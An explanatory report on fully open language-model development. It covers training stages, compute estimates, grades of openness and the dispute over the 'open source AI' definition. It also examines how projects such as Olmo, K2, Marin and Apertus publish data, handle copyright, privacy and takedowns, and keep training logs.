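# Fully open foundation-model development: how it can be audited, what it costs beside frontier training, and what it adds to safety assessment

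## What a training run produces and how much of it projects publish

A foundation model is a large AI model trained on broad data, which its developers or others can then adapt to many uses. The best-known are language models, which read and write text. Besides the finished model, training leaves behind the collected text, the programs that cleaned it, the settings, a record of how the training went, and copies of the model saved along the way. Commercial developers keep most or all of this private. A fully open project publishes it so that outsiders can study how the model was made and, if they have the hardware, rebuild it.

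Few projects are fully open. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), from the Swiss team that builds the Apertus models, says that fully open models are becoming rarer as development grows more complex and expensive. It also acknowledges that fully open models trail open-weight models, whose developers release the finished parameters but withhold the training data or parts of the method.

### From raw text to finished model

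A language model processes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of one. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. It does this using millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, and training adjusts them until the predictions are good. A training run is one continuous process of adjustment, from the initial weights to the final ones.

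A run consists of a great many small steps. In each step the machines read a batch of text, compare the model's predictions with the tokens that really followed, work out in which direction each parameter should move (the gradient), and move it a little. The quantity that falls as the predictions improve is the loss. For a text of T tokens x₁ … x_T it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ ln p(x_t | x₁ … x_{t−1}),

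the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens would have a loss of about 11.8. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, trained a small model with a vocabulary of that size. Its loss on held-out text, which the model never trained on, stood at 2.58 after 400 billion tokens, which corresponds to a typical probability of about one in thirteen for the right token.

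Loss figures from two projects can rarely be compared directly. *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) gives an example from Marin, a fully open project in the United States. One of Marin's models trained on a mix with more code, which lowers the loss, so its lower figure does not show that it is a better model.

Developers divide the work into three stages, which *K2-Horizon* (K2 Team, 2026) describes for a current family of six fully open models. The team belongs to the Institute of Foundation Models in Abu Dhabi. Its largest model is a mixture of experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the parameters. The model has 375 billion parameters, and each token uses 23 billion of them, called the active parameters. Model names often state both numbers, as in 375B-A23B.

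Pretraining comes first and takes most of the computation. The K2 Team trained the largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text, a good part of it synthetic (generated by the team's own pipelines). Because this stage takes so much computation, the team first ran small experiments to settle the main questions of how far each step should move the parameters (the learning rate) and how much of each kind of text to include. A project therefore has material worth publishing before the main run begins, including the dataset, the programs that built it and the tokenizer that cuts text into tokens. The small experiments are also worth publishing because they show the reasons for the recipe, which is the data mix, code, settings and order of stages that specify a run.

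The run then adds a training log and a series of checkpoints. A training log is the step-by-step record of loss, gradient size, settings, failures and changes. Marin's largest run used 18 trillion tokens at 46.1 million per step, which makes about 390,000 steps. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the parameters at one point in training. Resuming a run also requires the optimizer state, which consists of the running averages that the training program keeps for each parameter.

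Midtraining continues the same prediction task on a smaller, more carefully chosen mix of data. For the largest K2-Horizon model, this meant about 1.9 trillion tokens in four steps. The team raised the context window, the length of text the model can take in at once, from 32,000 to 512,000 tokens and let the learning rate fall to a tenth of its peak. Other projects call a similar phase the cooldown. It is short, but mistakes in it matter a great deal because the data are close to what benchmarks test. *Training Marin 32B* (Google Open Source Blog, 2025) reports that during the first cooldown of an earlier Marin model with 32 billion parameters, the developers found that a stored mathematics dataset had brought test material into the training data, a problem called contamination. They cleaned the data and ran the cooldown again. Someone with only the model's final weights could not reliably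 tell that this had happened.

The order of stages is also less tidy in practice than in a diagram. Marin's retrospective on its first model, which has 8 billion parameters, describes a cooldown from 3.78 to 4.78 trillion tokens, then a return to a high learning rate with a new data mix up to 11.1 trillion, then a second cooldown up to 12.75 trillion. The team had planned none of these phases and was reacting to changing deadlines and newly available data. A published recipe has to describe what the developers did, and readers can check that only against a log kept during training.

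Post-training turns a model that continues text into one that follows instructions and completes tasks. The K2 Team made five copies of the midtrained model and trained each by reinforcement learning in one field, such as search or scientific reasoning. Each copy acted in a test environment, a verifier scored the outcome, and the training program adjusted the parameters to make successful behavior more likely. The team then merged the five copies into one model and trained it further on worked examples. Post-training produces more varied material than pretraining does: example conversations, tasks, simulated environments, scoring programs and the separate expert models. Open projects also have the least to build on at this stage. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that very little good data for reinforcement learning is public, and that other young laboratories buy closed datasets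 from brokers.

Evaluation during all three stages produces test questions, evaluation code, and the model's raw answers. At the end, developers often add quantized builds, which are copies of the weights stored at lower numerical precision so that the model can run on smaller machines.

*K2-Horizon* lists a release of 380 checkpoints, the logs of 58 training runs, 17 code repositories and 21.6 terabytes of training data for six models. The final weights of all six total less than one terabyte, of which the largest model accounts for 758 gigabytes. That model has 68 checkpoints, which would fill about 50 terabytes if each were the same size as the final weights. The published datasets cover pretraining. For the two later stages, the team points to its released pipelines, which outsiders can use to regenerate the data. This is weaker than publishing the data itself, since a regenerated dataset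 may not match the original word for word.

### Measuring the size of a run

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the total FLOP of a run measures how large it was. A rule of thumb gives the total from two figures:

total FLOP ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. When the model reads a token, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. Computing the gradients afterwards costs about twice as much, another four. For a mixture of experts N is the number of active parameters, because the others do no work on that token.

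Marin trained a mixture-of-experts model with 129 billion parameters, 16 billion of them active, on one trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 16 billion × 1 trillion = 9.6 × 10²², and Dial puts the run at about 10²³. Using all 129 billion parameters would give a figure eight times too high. Marin's next model, Snowball, has 2 billion active parameters but was trained on ten trillion tokens, so the rule gives 1.2 × 10²³, which matches Dial's figure.

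The rule gives a rough estimate. It leaves out the computation that relates each token to all earlier ones, which grows with the context window, so it undercounts stages that train on very long texts. Projects also differ in whether they count the tables that translate tokens into numbers and back, which matters for small models. Open-1B has 1.61 billion parameters with these tables and 1.08 billion without them, so the estimate is either 3.9 × 10²¹ or 2.6 × 10²¹. The rule also covers only training on given text. In reinforcement learning, the model must also generate its own attempts, which takes extra computation.

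### Four grades of release

Donaghy and colleagues, who work at the company Gensyn, sort existing models into three tiers and propose a fourth. They call the third tier "open source", but that term is disputed, so "fully open" is the safer name.

Closed models, including the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are available only through the developer's own service. Outsiders can question these models and study the answers, which is enough for many tests of behaviour. But the developer decides what runs behind the interface, and Donaghy and colleagues note that it can restrict access or serve a weaker product than before. Results from a test in March may therefore not apply to the model served in June. Outsiders cannot examine the architecture, data or training at all.

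Open-weight models such as Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM are released with their trained weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can run the same weights, repeat a published benchmark, examine the model's internal computations and train it further. However, outsiders must trust the developer's account of how the weights were produced. Without the training data, they cannot check whether it contained a benchmark's questions, so they cannot be sure whether a good score reflects skill or memorization. Biases are also hard to find without the data, because a preference learned in training may go unnoticed until someone happens to test the model on that subject.

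A fully open model comes with its training data, code and recipe, and usually its checkpoints and logs. An outside researcher can search the training text for a test question or a person's name, follow an ability from checkpoint to checkpoint, compare the developers' account of a failure with the log, or continue training from a mid-run checkpoint under different conditions. The researcher could also repeat the whole run and should get a similar model, but the price often rules this out. *Puro-2B* (2026), a report on training a small model with consumer hardware, describes this gap as the difference between openness and practical accessibility.

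Even someone who can pay to repeat a training run cannot prove that the release is honest by doing so. Computers round decimal numbers, so the result of a long sum depends on the order in which the chip adds, and a faithful repetition on other hardware ends with slightly different weights. A little undisclosed data added by the developers could produce the same kind of mismatch. Donaghy and colleagues proposed the "fully auditable" grade in September 2026 to close this gap. It requires bitwise reproducibility, meaning that training gives exactly the same result on different hardware, so that an outsider can recompute any single training step and compare it with the published one. The only example so far is the company's own small Open-1B, whose audit covers only pretraining.

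Other labels are also in use. *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025) mentions researcher Irene Solaiman's six-tier gradient, *Puro-2B* refers to "open-recipe" models, and *Apertus 1.5* lists five things to open, the last of which is values. Whatever the label, the distinction between open-weight and fully open matters most to an outsider, and most releases are open-weight only. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), an audit of what developers disclose about pretraining, placed 27 of its 41 selected entries in the open-weight group and 14 in the more open group.

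### The dispute over "open source"

"Open source" has a settled meaning for ordinary software. The licence lets anyone use, study, modify and share the program, and the source code is provided in the form a programmer would want for making changes. It was unclear what that form is for a trained model. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the software definition, gave its answer in October 2024 with version 1.0 of the Open Source AI Definition.

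The definition keeps the four freedoms and requires the parameters, the complete code for preparing the data and for training and running the system, and "data information", but not the dataset itself. Data information is a description detailed enough for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". It must cover all data used, including data the developer cannot share, and list where to find any that is public or on sale.

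The reasons are largely legal. The initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* names medicine as a field where developers may lawfully train on data that they may not share. Copyright restricts ordinary text in the same way. According to an article on All Things Open, the European Union's exceptions for text and data mining permit training on protected works but not their redistribution, so a duty to publish could push developers into breaking the law. The meaning of "public domain" also differs from country to country, so a developer who feels safe using a text may not be able to promise that it is safe to use abroad.

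There were also practical reasons. In the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Training data access*, one participant argued that nobody can train a competitive language model from scratch on freely licensed text alone, and that under a strict rule the label would cover little except toys and research models. The initiative's *Explaining the concept of Data information*, written while the definition was a draft, says that developers who name their sources expose themselves to complaints, while secretive competitors with much the same data escape them because complaints against those competitors are much harder to prove. Volunteers who analysed existing systems for the initiative also judged the code for training and data processing more important than the data for modifying a model.

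The best-known objection came within days from the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free software. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of “Open Source”*, Kühn (2024) argues that the definition fails because it does not require that the public be able to reproduce the scientific process behind a system. He thinks the initiative wanted some existing models to qualify and so made the first companies' practice the standard. He would have preferred "recommendations" until the field is better understood. Kühn does not claim to know the right rule, but he calls freely licensed public training data the ideal and expects the search for an acceptable compromise to take a decade. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) reports a stricter view among some members of the Debian project, which distributes a free operating system. They think most models that satisfy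 the definition could not enter Debian because the training data cannot be redistributed as source.

The critics are right that a model can be called open source AI even if no outsider can reproduce it. A hospital could train a model on patient records, describe the records carefully, publish the code and weights, and use the label. The initiative acknowledges this, giving nearly the same example and counting it as a gain because another hospital could build its own version from its own patients' records. It argues that the software definition never required reproducible builds either, and only made them possible. That comparison seems weak, because anyone who receives source code can at least compile it into a working program, but no one can run training code on a description of missing data.

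Part of the disagreement arises because "open data" can mean either that anyone can download the training text or that all of it carries a free licence. A project that lacks the rights to some of the web pages in its data can meet the first demand but not the second. Anyone can then search the text and, with enough money, repeat the training run. Most of what an auditor needs depends on the text being available and hardly at all on its licence, so the legal argument against requiring free licences is a weaker objection to releasing the text than the debate suggests.

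The initiative's own texts differ on training data. The definition asks for a list of publicly available training data and where to obtain it. The *Answers* go further and state that data the developer may legally reshare "must be shared". Nobody awards the label, and the initiative does not review individual systems. In its trial round, Pythia, OLMo, T5 and two LLM360 models passed, while Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, but the initiative states that these results are not certificates.

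*The Model Openness Framework*, which the Linux Foundation published in March 2024, divides a release into 17 components and sorts releases into three classes, each of which includes the requirements of the one below it. Class III, Open Model, requires the architecture, the final parameters, a technical report, evaluation results, and short descriptions of the model and its data. Class II, Open Tooling, adds the code for training, evaluating and running the model, together with the evaluation data. Class I, Open Science, adds a research paper, the datasets, the code that prepared them, and intermediate checkpoints. The developers must publish the datasets, but may do so under any licence or none.

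A component under a restrictive licence does not count at all, and the release drops to whatever class the remaining components support. The description of Class I mentions training logs, but they are not among the 17 components, and the detailed rules only recommend them. The framework has influenced both sides of the argument over definitions. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) says the Open Source Initiative's draft drew on 11 of the framework's components, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) reports that the OECD used the framework as the reference for its 2025 primer on openness.

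### The main fully open projects

The European Open Source AI Index, last updated on 27 August 2026, lists well over a hundred model families, of which only a small part are fully open. The table shows the ones that are mentioned most often. Entries from before 2025 are useful for historical comparison but are not a guide to what a project can achieve now.

| Project | Who runs it | Date | Largest model | What is published |
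|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | BigScience Workshop, a research collaboration | 2022 (history) | 176B | Weights under a licence that restricts some uses, code, logs, part of the data |
| Pythia | EleutherAI | 2023 (history) | 12B | Weights, data, code, checkpoints |
| LLM360 / K2 | Institute of Foundation Models, Abu Dhabi | Amber 2023 (history); K2-Horizon September 2026 | 375B, 23B active | Weights, pretraining data, code, logs, checkpoints; pipelines for the later data |
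| OLMo | Ai2, a non-profit institute in Seattle | First models 2024 (history); Olmo 3 November 2025, 3.1 December 2025 | 32B | Weights, data, code, checkpoints from every stage |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | September 2025; version 1.5 October 2026 | 70B | Weights, data, code, recipe |
| SmolLM3 | Hugging Face | July 2025 | 3B | Weights, data mix, code and settings, checkpoints |
| Marin | Open Athena; began at Stanford | First models 2025; Snowball October 2026 | 535B, 23B active; pretraining finished 5 November 2026 | Code, data, experiments, settings and logs, during the run |

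The older entries already contained most of the components. When Ai2 released the first OLMo, a post in *Training data access* listed the full pretraining dataset of three trillion tokens, the code that produced it, training logs, and more than 500 checkpoints per model, one for every thousand steps. Projects now try to cover more of the process. Ai2 uses the term "model flow", which its *Olmo 3* defines as every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency needed to create and modify a model, including post-training. The European index rates the data and weights of the base model separately from those of the version that people use. Readers who compare projects should do the same, because a release can disclose much about pretraining and little about later stages.

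Models have also grown. Until 2026, the largest current projects in the table had models with 70 billion parameters or fewer. When the K2 Team released its models on 3 September 2026, the institute's founder, Eric Xing, told Reuters that he wanted to set a reference point for what a truly open release can look like. On the same day, *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (Hall, 2026) announced a run with even more parameters. The team behind that run had grown from one full-time employee to ten in a year.

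The K2 models were published with their training history after training had finished, while Marin publishes as it works. Marin calls itself an open lab, and *Stanford's Marin foundation model* (Kilaru and Hall, 2025) describes the project's aim as to make the whole process of developing a model public, including the experiments. For the 535-billion-parameter run, the architecture, the data and a prediction of the loss were on a public page while the model was still training.

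## Publishing the training data

The training text causes more legal trouble than anything else a fully open project publishes, and it is also what auditors need most. Dolma 3, the dataset Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models, is a useful example because Ai2 counted how much data remained after almost every processing step.

### From web crawl to training mix

Most of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Ai2 started from 104 of its snapshots, with a cutoff at the end of 2024. Together they held 252.6 billion documents. A program removed the page formatting and kept the readable text.

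Ai2 then used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, identified by their addresses; documents that were very short, very long, or full of symbols or repeated phrases; and anything a language classifier did not recognize as English. This left 38.8 billion documents, about 15 percent of the collection. Developers can also filter out hazardous text at this stage.

Web crawls contain the same text many times over, because crawlers return to the same sites and sites copy one another. Ai2 removed duplicates in three passes. In the first, it computed a hash of each document, a short code that in practice is the same only for identical text, and kept one document per code. This cut the collection to 12.8 billion documents. The second pass looked for near-copies, such as an article that appears on two sites under different headers. Comparing billions of documents pair by pair would take far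 too long, so Ai2 used MinHash, which estimates the overlap between documents from short fingerprints. Ai2 then checked every pair within each group of suspected copies and kept the most recently crawled version, which left 9.8 billion documents. The final pass cut repeated passages of 500 bytes or more within documents, keeping at least one copy of each. It removed 14 percent of the text but few whole documents, leaving 9.7 billion documents, or 8.14 trillion tokens.

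Ai2 sorted these documents into 24 topics and split each topic into 20 bands of estimated quality. A small classifier estimated quality only by how closely each page resembled a set of good examples, which included chatbot conversations and plain-language explanations.

Ai2 collected 238 million academic PDFs separately with its own crawler, and 108 million remained after text extraction and filtering. It added code, mathematical web pages, papers from the preprint server arXiv, and Wikipedia, which brought the pool to 9.31 trillion tokens. Ai2 trained the model on a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens drawn from this pool, using some sources several times and others only in part.

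| Source | Tokens in the pool | Tokens in the mix | Mix divided by pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 8.14 trillion | 4.51 trillion | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 972 billion | 805 billion | 0.83 |
| Code | 137 billion | 409 billion | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 34.1 billion | 152 billion | 4.5 |
| arXiv papers | 21.4 billion | 50.8 billion | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 3.69 billion | 2.51 billion | 0.68 |
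| Total | 9.31 trillion | 5.93 trillion | 0.64 |

To choose the proportions, Ai2 trained many tiny models of 30 million parameters, each on 3 billion tokens in a different mix, and tested them on a set of tasks. For each task, it fitted an equation that predicts the result from the mix. It then searched for the mix with the best predicted average that didn't repeat any source more than about four to seven times. Within each web topic, better pages appear more often. In the example Ai2 gives, the lowest 40 percent by quality are removed and the top 5 percent appear seven times. Ai2 worked out the web proportions on an older public dataset while its own was unfinished, and expected them to carry over.

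Ai2 removed test questions mainly from the data for the later stages, where it believes models memorize most strongly. These stages use far less text. Midtraining, for example, took 100 billion tokens from a pool of 2.19 trillion. A program takes short word sequences from each document at regular intervals and looks them up in an index of benchmark questions. If it finds a match, it checks the surrounding text and discards the document if enough of that also matches. The first version missed questions from two reading tests, SQuAD and DROP, because it processed them incorrectly.

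The search found complete test or validation sets, many of them in well-known public datasets. To measure the effect, Ai2 ran midtraining on both the cleaned and the uncleaned data. With the cleaned data, some scores were lower, including those on DROP and SQuAD, but the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked completely, was higher. Marin's developers had seen the same thing and attributed it to the leaked questions being laid out differently from the benchmark's. Scores alone therefore don't reliably show contamination, so an auditor has to search the text, including the pretraining mix, which Ai2 cleaned less thoroughly.

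The last step before training sets the order in which the model reads the data. The training program joins documents end to end, cuts them into sequences of 8,192 tokens (about 724 million sequences for the whole mix), and shuffles the sequences. The shuffle starts from a number called the seed, and anyone who uses the same seed and method gets the same order. MaxText's *OLMo numpy pipeline (dataset_type=olmo_grain)* explains how to read Ai2's files with MaxText, an open-source training program. In that setup, the seed, the machine's share of the data and the step number determine the text at any step, so nobody has to store the order itself.

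Ai2 published both the pool and the mix. It also released samples of 150 billion tokens for pretraining and 10 billion for midtraining so that researchers with little hardware can run experiments.

### What a manifest has to record

Another team could start from a one-line list of Dolma 3's sources and end up with very different text, because only about one in eighty of the original web documents reached the final mix. The developers' choices of filters, thresholds and proportions excluded the rest.

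A dataset's name alone does not identify the exact training data, because datasets have versions. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026), a study of what language models say about themselves, counts how often certain phrases occur in training text. For OLMo 2, it had to use Dolma v1.7 as a stand-in for the model's actual training mix, so the rates are approximate. In the Open Source Initiative's forum thread *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*, one participant noted that an earlier OLMo's model card cited two instruction datasets without stating their versions. The same participant relayed another's complaint about datasets that developers share through Google Drive, with no version history and no hash of the exact data.

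A manifest solves this by identifying the text exactly, in a form that a program can read. A complete one would contain the following.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Snapshots and cutoff dates | 104 Common Crawl snapshots to 31 December 2024; Wikipedia as of March 2023 |
| Extraction programs and filters, with versions and thresholds | Versions 0.1.49 to 0.1.53 of Ai2's PDF reader; the classifiers for topic and quality |
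| Every data file, with its hash | Ai2's file list for the pretraining mix, to which a project should add hashes |
| Share and repetition limit of each source | Code at 6.9 percent of the Dolma 3 mix |
| Tokenizer and sequence length | The Dolma 3 tokenizer; 8,192 tokens |
| Seed and shuffling method | One shuffle of all sequences for each pass through the data |
| Text that the model reads but does not learn from | Sequences in which a short phrase repeats 32 times or more |
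| Web address and licence of each document | Common Corpus, for most of its documents |
| Removals since publication | Date, reason and position of each removed document |

Much of this already exists as settings in the training code. In OLMo-core's *Data Mixing*, the manual for Ai2's training program, each source has an entry with its file paths, its share of the tokens and a limit on repetition. Publishing the settings file costs nothing. File formats also need a note. Ai2's token files have an extension that normally indicates a header describing the contents, but according to MaxText's instructions, they have no header. The files contain only a sequence of four-byte numbers, one per token, or about 24 terabytes for the mix.

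Even Dolma 3 falls slightly short of this standard. Ai2 states in a footnote that the mixes it released are reconstructions of the data sampled during training. They cover all the tokens the model trained on but are not a recording of the original stream. The repository described in Ai2's *Dolma 3 Pool* holds only the web pages and PDFs. It links to other repositories for the remaining four sources, two of them belonging to Hugging Face and one to the RedPajama project. Those four sources make up 2 percent of the pool but 10 percent of the final mix. Anyone building a different mix from the pool therefore depends on outside datasets staying unchanged.

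### Rights to the text

Dolma 3 follows the most common approach to the copyright problem, which is to publish web text as collected. Ai2's own crawler obeys robots.txt, the file in which a site's operator tells crawlers what they may visit, and does not bypass paywalls. But Ai2 did not ask the writers of billions of pages for permission. The dataset carries an open licence, the Open Data Commons Attribution License, but Ai2 told users of an earlier Dolma that the licences and terms of the original sources bind them too. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers have relied on the American doctrine of fair use for such data, and that a growing number of lawsuits challenge it.

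Langlais and colleagues, most of whom work at the French company PleIAs, by contrast built Common Corpus from text that is out of copyright or under an open licence. Its approximately two trillion tokens come from government documents, old books and newspapers, scientific papers, code, and some web text. When the team could not rely on a library's assurance that a work was free to use, it checked the author's dates and the work's age itself. Common Corpus overlaps little with ordinary web data. Less than 2 percent of the pages in the 1,000 largest domains of FineWeb, a popular web dataset, also appear in it.

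Common Pile, from the research group EleutherAI, applies a similar rule to English text and holds about one trillion tokens. EleutherAI took legal advice on what counts as open. *The Common Pile v0.1* describes how the group settled on the Open Knowledge Foundation's definition, which allows licences that require users to share adapted works on the same terms. Open Future's *Common Pile and Institutional Books datasets chart two pathways for AI Commons* (2025) reports that Harvard Law School Library's data initiative released a collection of books in the same week in June 2025 as Common Pile.

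The licensed text that the strict rule allows is good enough for small models. Langlais and colleagues trained two on Common Corpus and found them comparable to others of their size. This result is little guide to large models, for which the main difficulty is finding enough text. Ai2 cites earlier research showing that text loses value quickly after a handful of repetitions, and its own experiments led it to a limit of seven. Three passes through Common Corpus would supply as many tokens as the Dolma 3 mix, but the largest K2-Horizon model, with 15.1 trillion pretraining tokens, would need between seven and eight, and Marin's largest run, with 18 trillion, would need nine. A project of that size would have to find more licensed text or generate some. Old books also bring scanning errors, which the PleIAs team had to write special tools to correct.

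The Swiss Apertus project takes a position between these two, training on web text but applying opt-outs retroactively. If a site's robots.txt file now blocks AI crawlers, the team also removes pages collected from that site in earlier years. How much data this removes depends on what counts as an objection. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate for C4, an older web dataset, in which terms of service restricted crawling for 45 percent of the data but sites blocked crawlers outright for only 5 percent. Good sources are disproportionately affected. Only a site's operator can opt out through robots.txt, so a novelist whose chapters appear on someone else's site cannot use it to object. For the dataset to be reproducible, the manifest must state the date when the team read the robots.txt files, since a later check would remove different pages.

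### Personal data and takedowns

Privacy, like copyright, is a reason to leave text out. A bank statement in a private training set does harm if the model repeats it, but in a public dataset anyone can find it with a search. Ai2 filtered its PDFs by document type as well as by sensitive information, because a conference paper and a bank statement may both contain a name and an employer, yet only the paper is meant for the public. One language model checked the first page for sensitive information, another classified the document from its first 5,000 characters, and Ai2 used fixed rules to choose which combinations to drop. This removed 4.9 percent of the PDFs that remained at that point. Both checks could miss private details further into a long file, and Ai2 lists no comparable step for its web pages, which supply three quarters of the mix.

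Some unsuitable material is found only after publication, and the project then has to remove it. Langlais and colleagues list several cases. Books3, a collection of books used to train many models, was taken down after a copyright complaint. The image dataset LAION went offline when researchers found child abuse material in it and returned after a clean-up. The developer of GEITje, a Dutch language model, withdrew the model itself because of complaints about its training data. The MATH benchmark had to be removed from the hosting site Hugging Face. Ai2 had generated part of its midtraining data from the 7,500 training problems in MATH, so outsiders who want to repeat that step now need to get a copy elsewhere.

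A dataset that loses a few thousand documents out of billions will still train a very similar model, but the loss can make it harder to repeat the original run exactly. In MaxText's implementation of Ai2's method, a single shuffle orders all the sequences, and the order depends on how many there are. If a project deletes a document and rebuilds the files, the later text moves up and the number of sequences may change, which would reorder the entire run. It is safer to overwrite the deleted text with the same number of blank tokens and record the position and hash of the original. This preserves the order, and outsiders can still repeat every training step except those that contained the missing text.

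Deleting text from the dataset makes questions about that text hard to answer. For example, outsiders can no longer check whether the model memorized a particular book. Where the law permits, projects could give approved researchers controlled access to removed material, though not to illegal images. Apart from fairness to writers, an advantage of openly licensed text is that few people have grounds to demand its removal, so the dataset is more likely to survive.

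### A partial release: Nemotron 3 Super

NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super is a mixture-of-experts model with 120.6 billion parameters, 12.7 billion of them active, trained on 25 trillion tokens. In *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025), the company promised to release its recipes and all data "for which we hold redistribution rights". Under that condition, it released only part of the training data. NVIDIA's pretraining documentation, *Stage 0*, estimates that the released datasets cover 8 to 10 trillion tokens, or about 40 to 50 percent of the mix. But 8 to 10 trillion is 32 to 40 percent of 25 trillion. NVIDIA does not explain the discrepancy, though it may be counting repeated text in one figure and not in the other.

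The list of missing data covers about 20 percent of the mix, with code at about 14 percent and three smaller categories at about 2 percent each. At least another 30 percent is neither released nor listed as missing. On the model's page, NVIDIA writes that it has disclosed all the datasets and released "major portions" of the pretraining text. As with Dolma 3, disclosing a dataset's name does not give outsiders its text.

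NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super Training Recipe* describes the public code as a complete and reproducible pipeline, but notes that the code trains only on the released data and that results will differ from the published benchmarks. An outsider who follows the recipe and gets a weaker model cannot tell whether the cause is the unreleased data or an error or omission in the recipe.

The release is still valuable. Its 8 to 10 trillion tokens exceed the whole Dolma 3 mix, and a team that wants text for a new model may prefer it. It also includes a dataset of about 3.5 million multiple-choice questions in the style of the MMLU benchmark, which NVIDIA built from MMLU's auxiliary training questions, and another of about 15 million programming problems based on concepts from the HumanEval benchmark. NVIDIA reports scores on MMLU and on an extended HumanEval, and readers can now take this practice material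 into account when interpreting them.

### Text written or filtered by other models

A project can publish all its training data and still depend on models whose training data are secret. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht raises this problem with Olmo in *Open and Shut*. He wants models that any team could build from scratch with the training text, software and computing power. But Meta's Llama helped select the mathematical web pages in Olmo's Dolma 3 dataset, Alibaba's Qwen wrote some of the mathematics for later training stages, and OpenAI's models wrote some of the reasoning examples. Recht asks whether this ends the claim to full openness. He does not consider himself a purist and would still count the pages Llama selected as open, since anyone can download them. One of his readers replied that an open collection should contain nothing from closed models.

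The dependence is strongest in midtraining. Ai2 labels 58 billion of the 100 billion midtraining tokens synthetic. Much of that text came from language models, though 5 billion tokens are older benchmark questions set into templates. In pretraining, Ai2 used other models mostly to select text. It used Google's Gemma to help decide which PDFs to drop, and its quality classifier was trained on examples of good pages that included WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT.

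Licences explain some of this. Ai2 found that SwallowMath, a dataset rewritten by Llama models, improved results, but the dataset's licence carried restrictions. Ai2 therefore repeated the rewriting with Qwen, using the same instructions. In short trial runs, the new version raised the score on the MATH benchmark by 18.5 points, against 16.0 for the original. A similar remake of a programming dataset gained 5.0 points, against 10.3 for the original with the same amount of text, and matched the original only when Ai2 used more of the remade text.

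Olmo 3 passes Recht's own test, because the generated text is public and a team can train on it without contacting OpenAI. But if an odd belief or a slanted phrase came from GPT-4.1, outsiders can trace it to the generated document and no further. Contamination is also harder to detect, since a model trained on a benchmark may reproduce the questions in other words, which a search for matching word sequences will miss. If the provider retires the model, nobody can run the generation step again. There is also a legal risk. Recht notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants the United States to ban industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training one model on another's output.

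Fully open projects can reduce the dependence by using each other's models. Ai2 tried several closed and open models for the synthetic exercises in its long documents and chose its own OLMo 2, whose training data are public. Those exercises are fairly simple, such as counting how often a word occurs. Ai2 still used OpenAI's models for difficult reasoning.

### The shortage of post-training data

Unlike web text, which already exists in large amounts, good post-training data mostly has to be made. Feuer reported that little of it is public, and links to an article titled "There is no post-training data commons" by Open Athena, Marin's parent organization. The amounts can be small. According to *Who Put the I in AI?*, the worked examples in one widely used Ai2 collection total about 0.65 billion tokens, roughly a ten-thousandth of the Dolma 3 mix.

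The expense comes from writing tasks and checking answers. The text of a reinforcement-learning problem is of little use without the program that scores the answer and the environment in which the model works. For preference data, which teach a model to favour one answer over another, the release must mark which answer was preferred. Otherwise, counting how often a phrase occurs can't show whether training encouraged it.

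More post-training data is now public. Ai2 released datasets for every post-training stage of Olmo 3. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Super Technical Report* lists reinforcement-learning environments and worked examples among NVIDIA's releases, although the company's pretraining data has gaps. The Marin team made more than 100 post-trained versions of Snowball and kept a public map that links each to its data, code and design decisions. Fourteen models lie on the path to the released one, so a description of the final dataset alone would leave out much of how the model was developed.

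Companies have also begun to share the tools used to build training environments. Hugging Face announced in *The Open Source Community is backing OpenEnv for Agentic RL* (2026) that a committee including NVIDIA, Prime Intellect and Meta's PyTorch group would coordinate OpenEnv, which is used to build environments such as terminals and browsers. A common tool makes environments easier to exchange, but someone still has to write the tasks and agree to give them away.

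## Recording a run in public while it happens

Published data and code show what a model could have learned from, but outsiders need the training log to find out where the run crashed, which settings the developers changed along the way, and which repairs they tried and abandoned. A log written during the run is better evidence of these events than a report written at the end.

### What a useful log holds

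The training program can record most of the figures automatically. The examples below come from Marin 32B, which Marin trained in public in the summer of 2025.

| What to record | Why it helps | Example from Marin 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss at every step, and loss on held-out text at intervals | If only the training loss jumps, the cause is probably the data | This happened near step 190,000 |
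| Gradient norm and update norm (the overall size of the gradient, and of the change to the parameters) | They often jump before the loss does | Gradient norm was usually about 0.2 |
| Data position and the mix in use | Identifies the text behind any step | A Python dataset joined the mix at about step 174,000 |
| Configuration, with the step of every change | Readers can recompute token totals and spot mistakes | Batches shrank from 8,192 to 7,680 sequences at step 18,500 and grew back at 21,010 |
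| Restarts and hardware | Explains gaps and odd settings | The smaller batch divided evenly among three groups of chips after the team lost a fourth |
| Human decisions and their reasons | No program records them | The team tolerated jumps in the loss because the model recovered quickly |

Large projects began to publish such records in 2022. Meta released OPT-175B with a logbook in which engineers had noted crashes, restarts and changes to the learning rate as they happened, but it published the logbook only after training had ended. BigScience put BLOOM's training curves online while the model was training and kept a public record of problems with the run.

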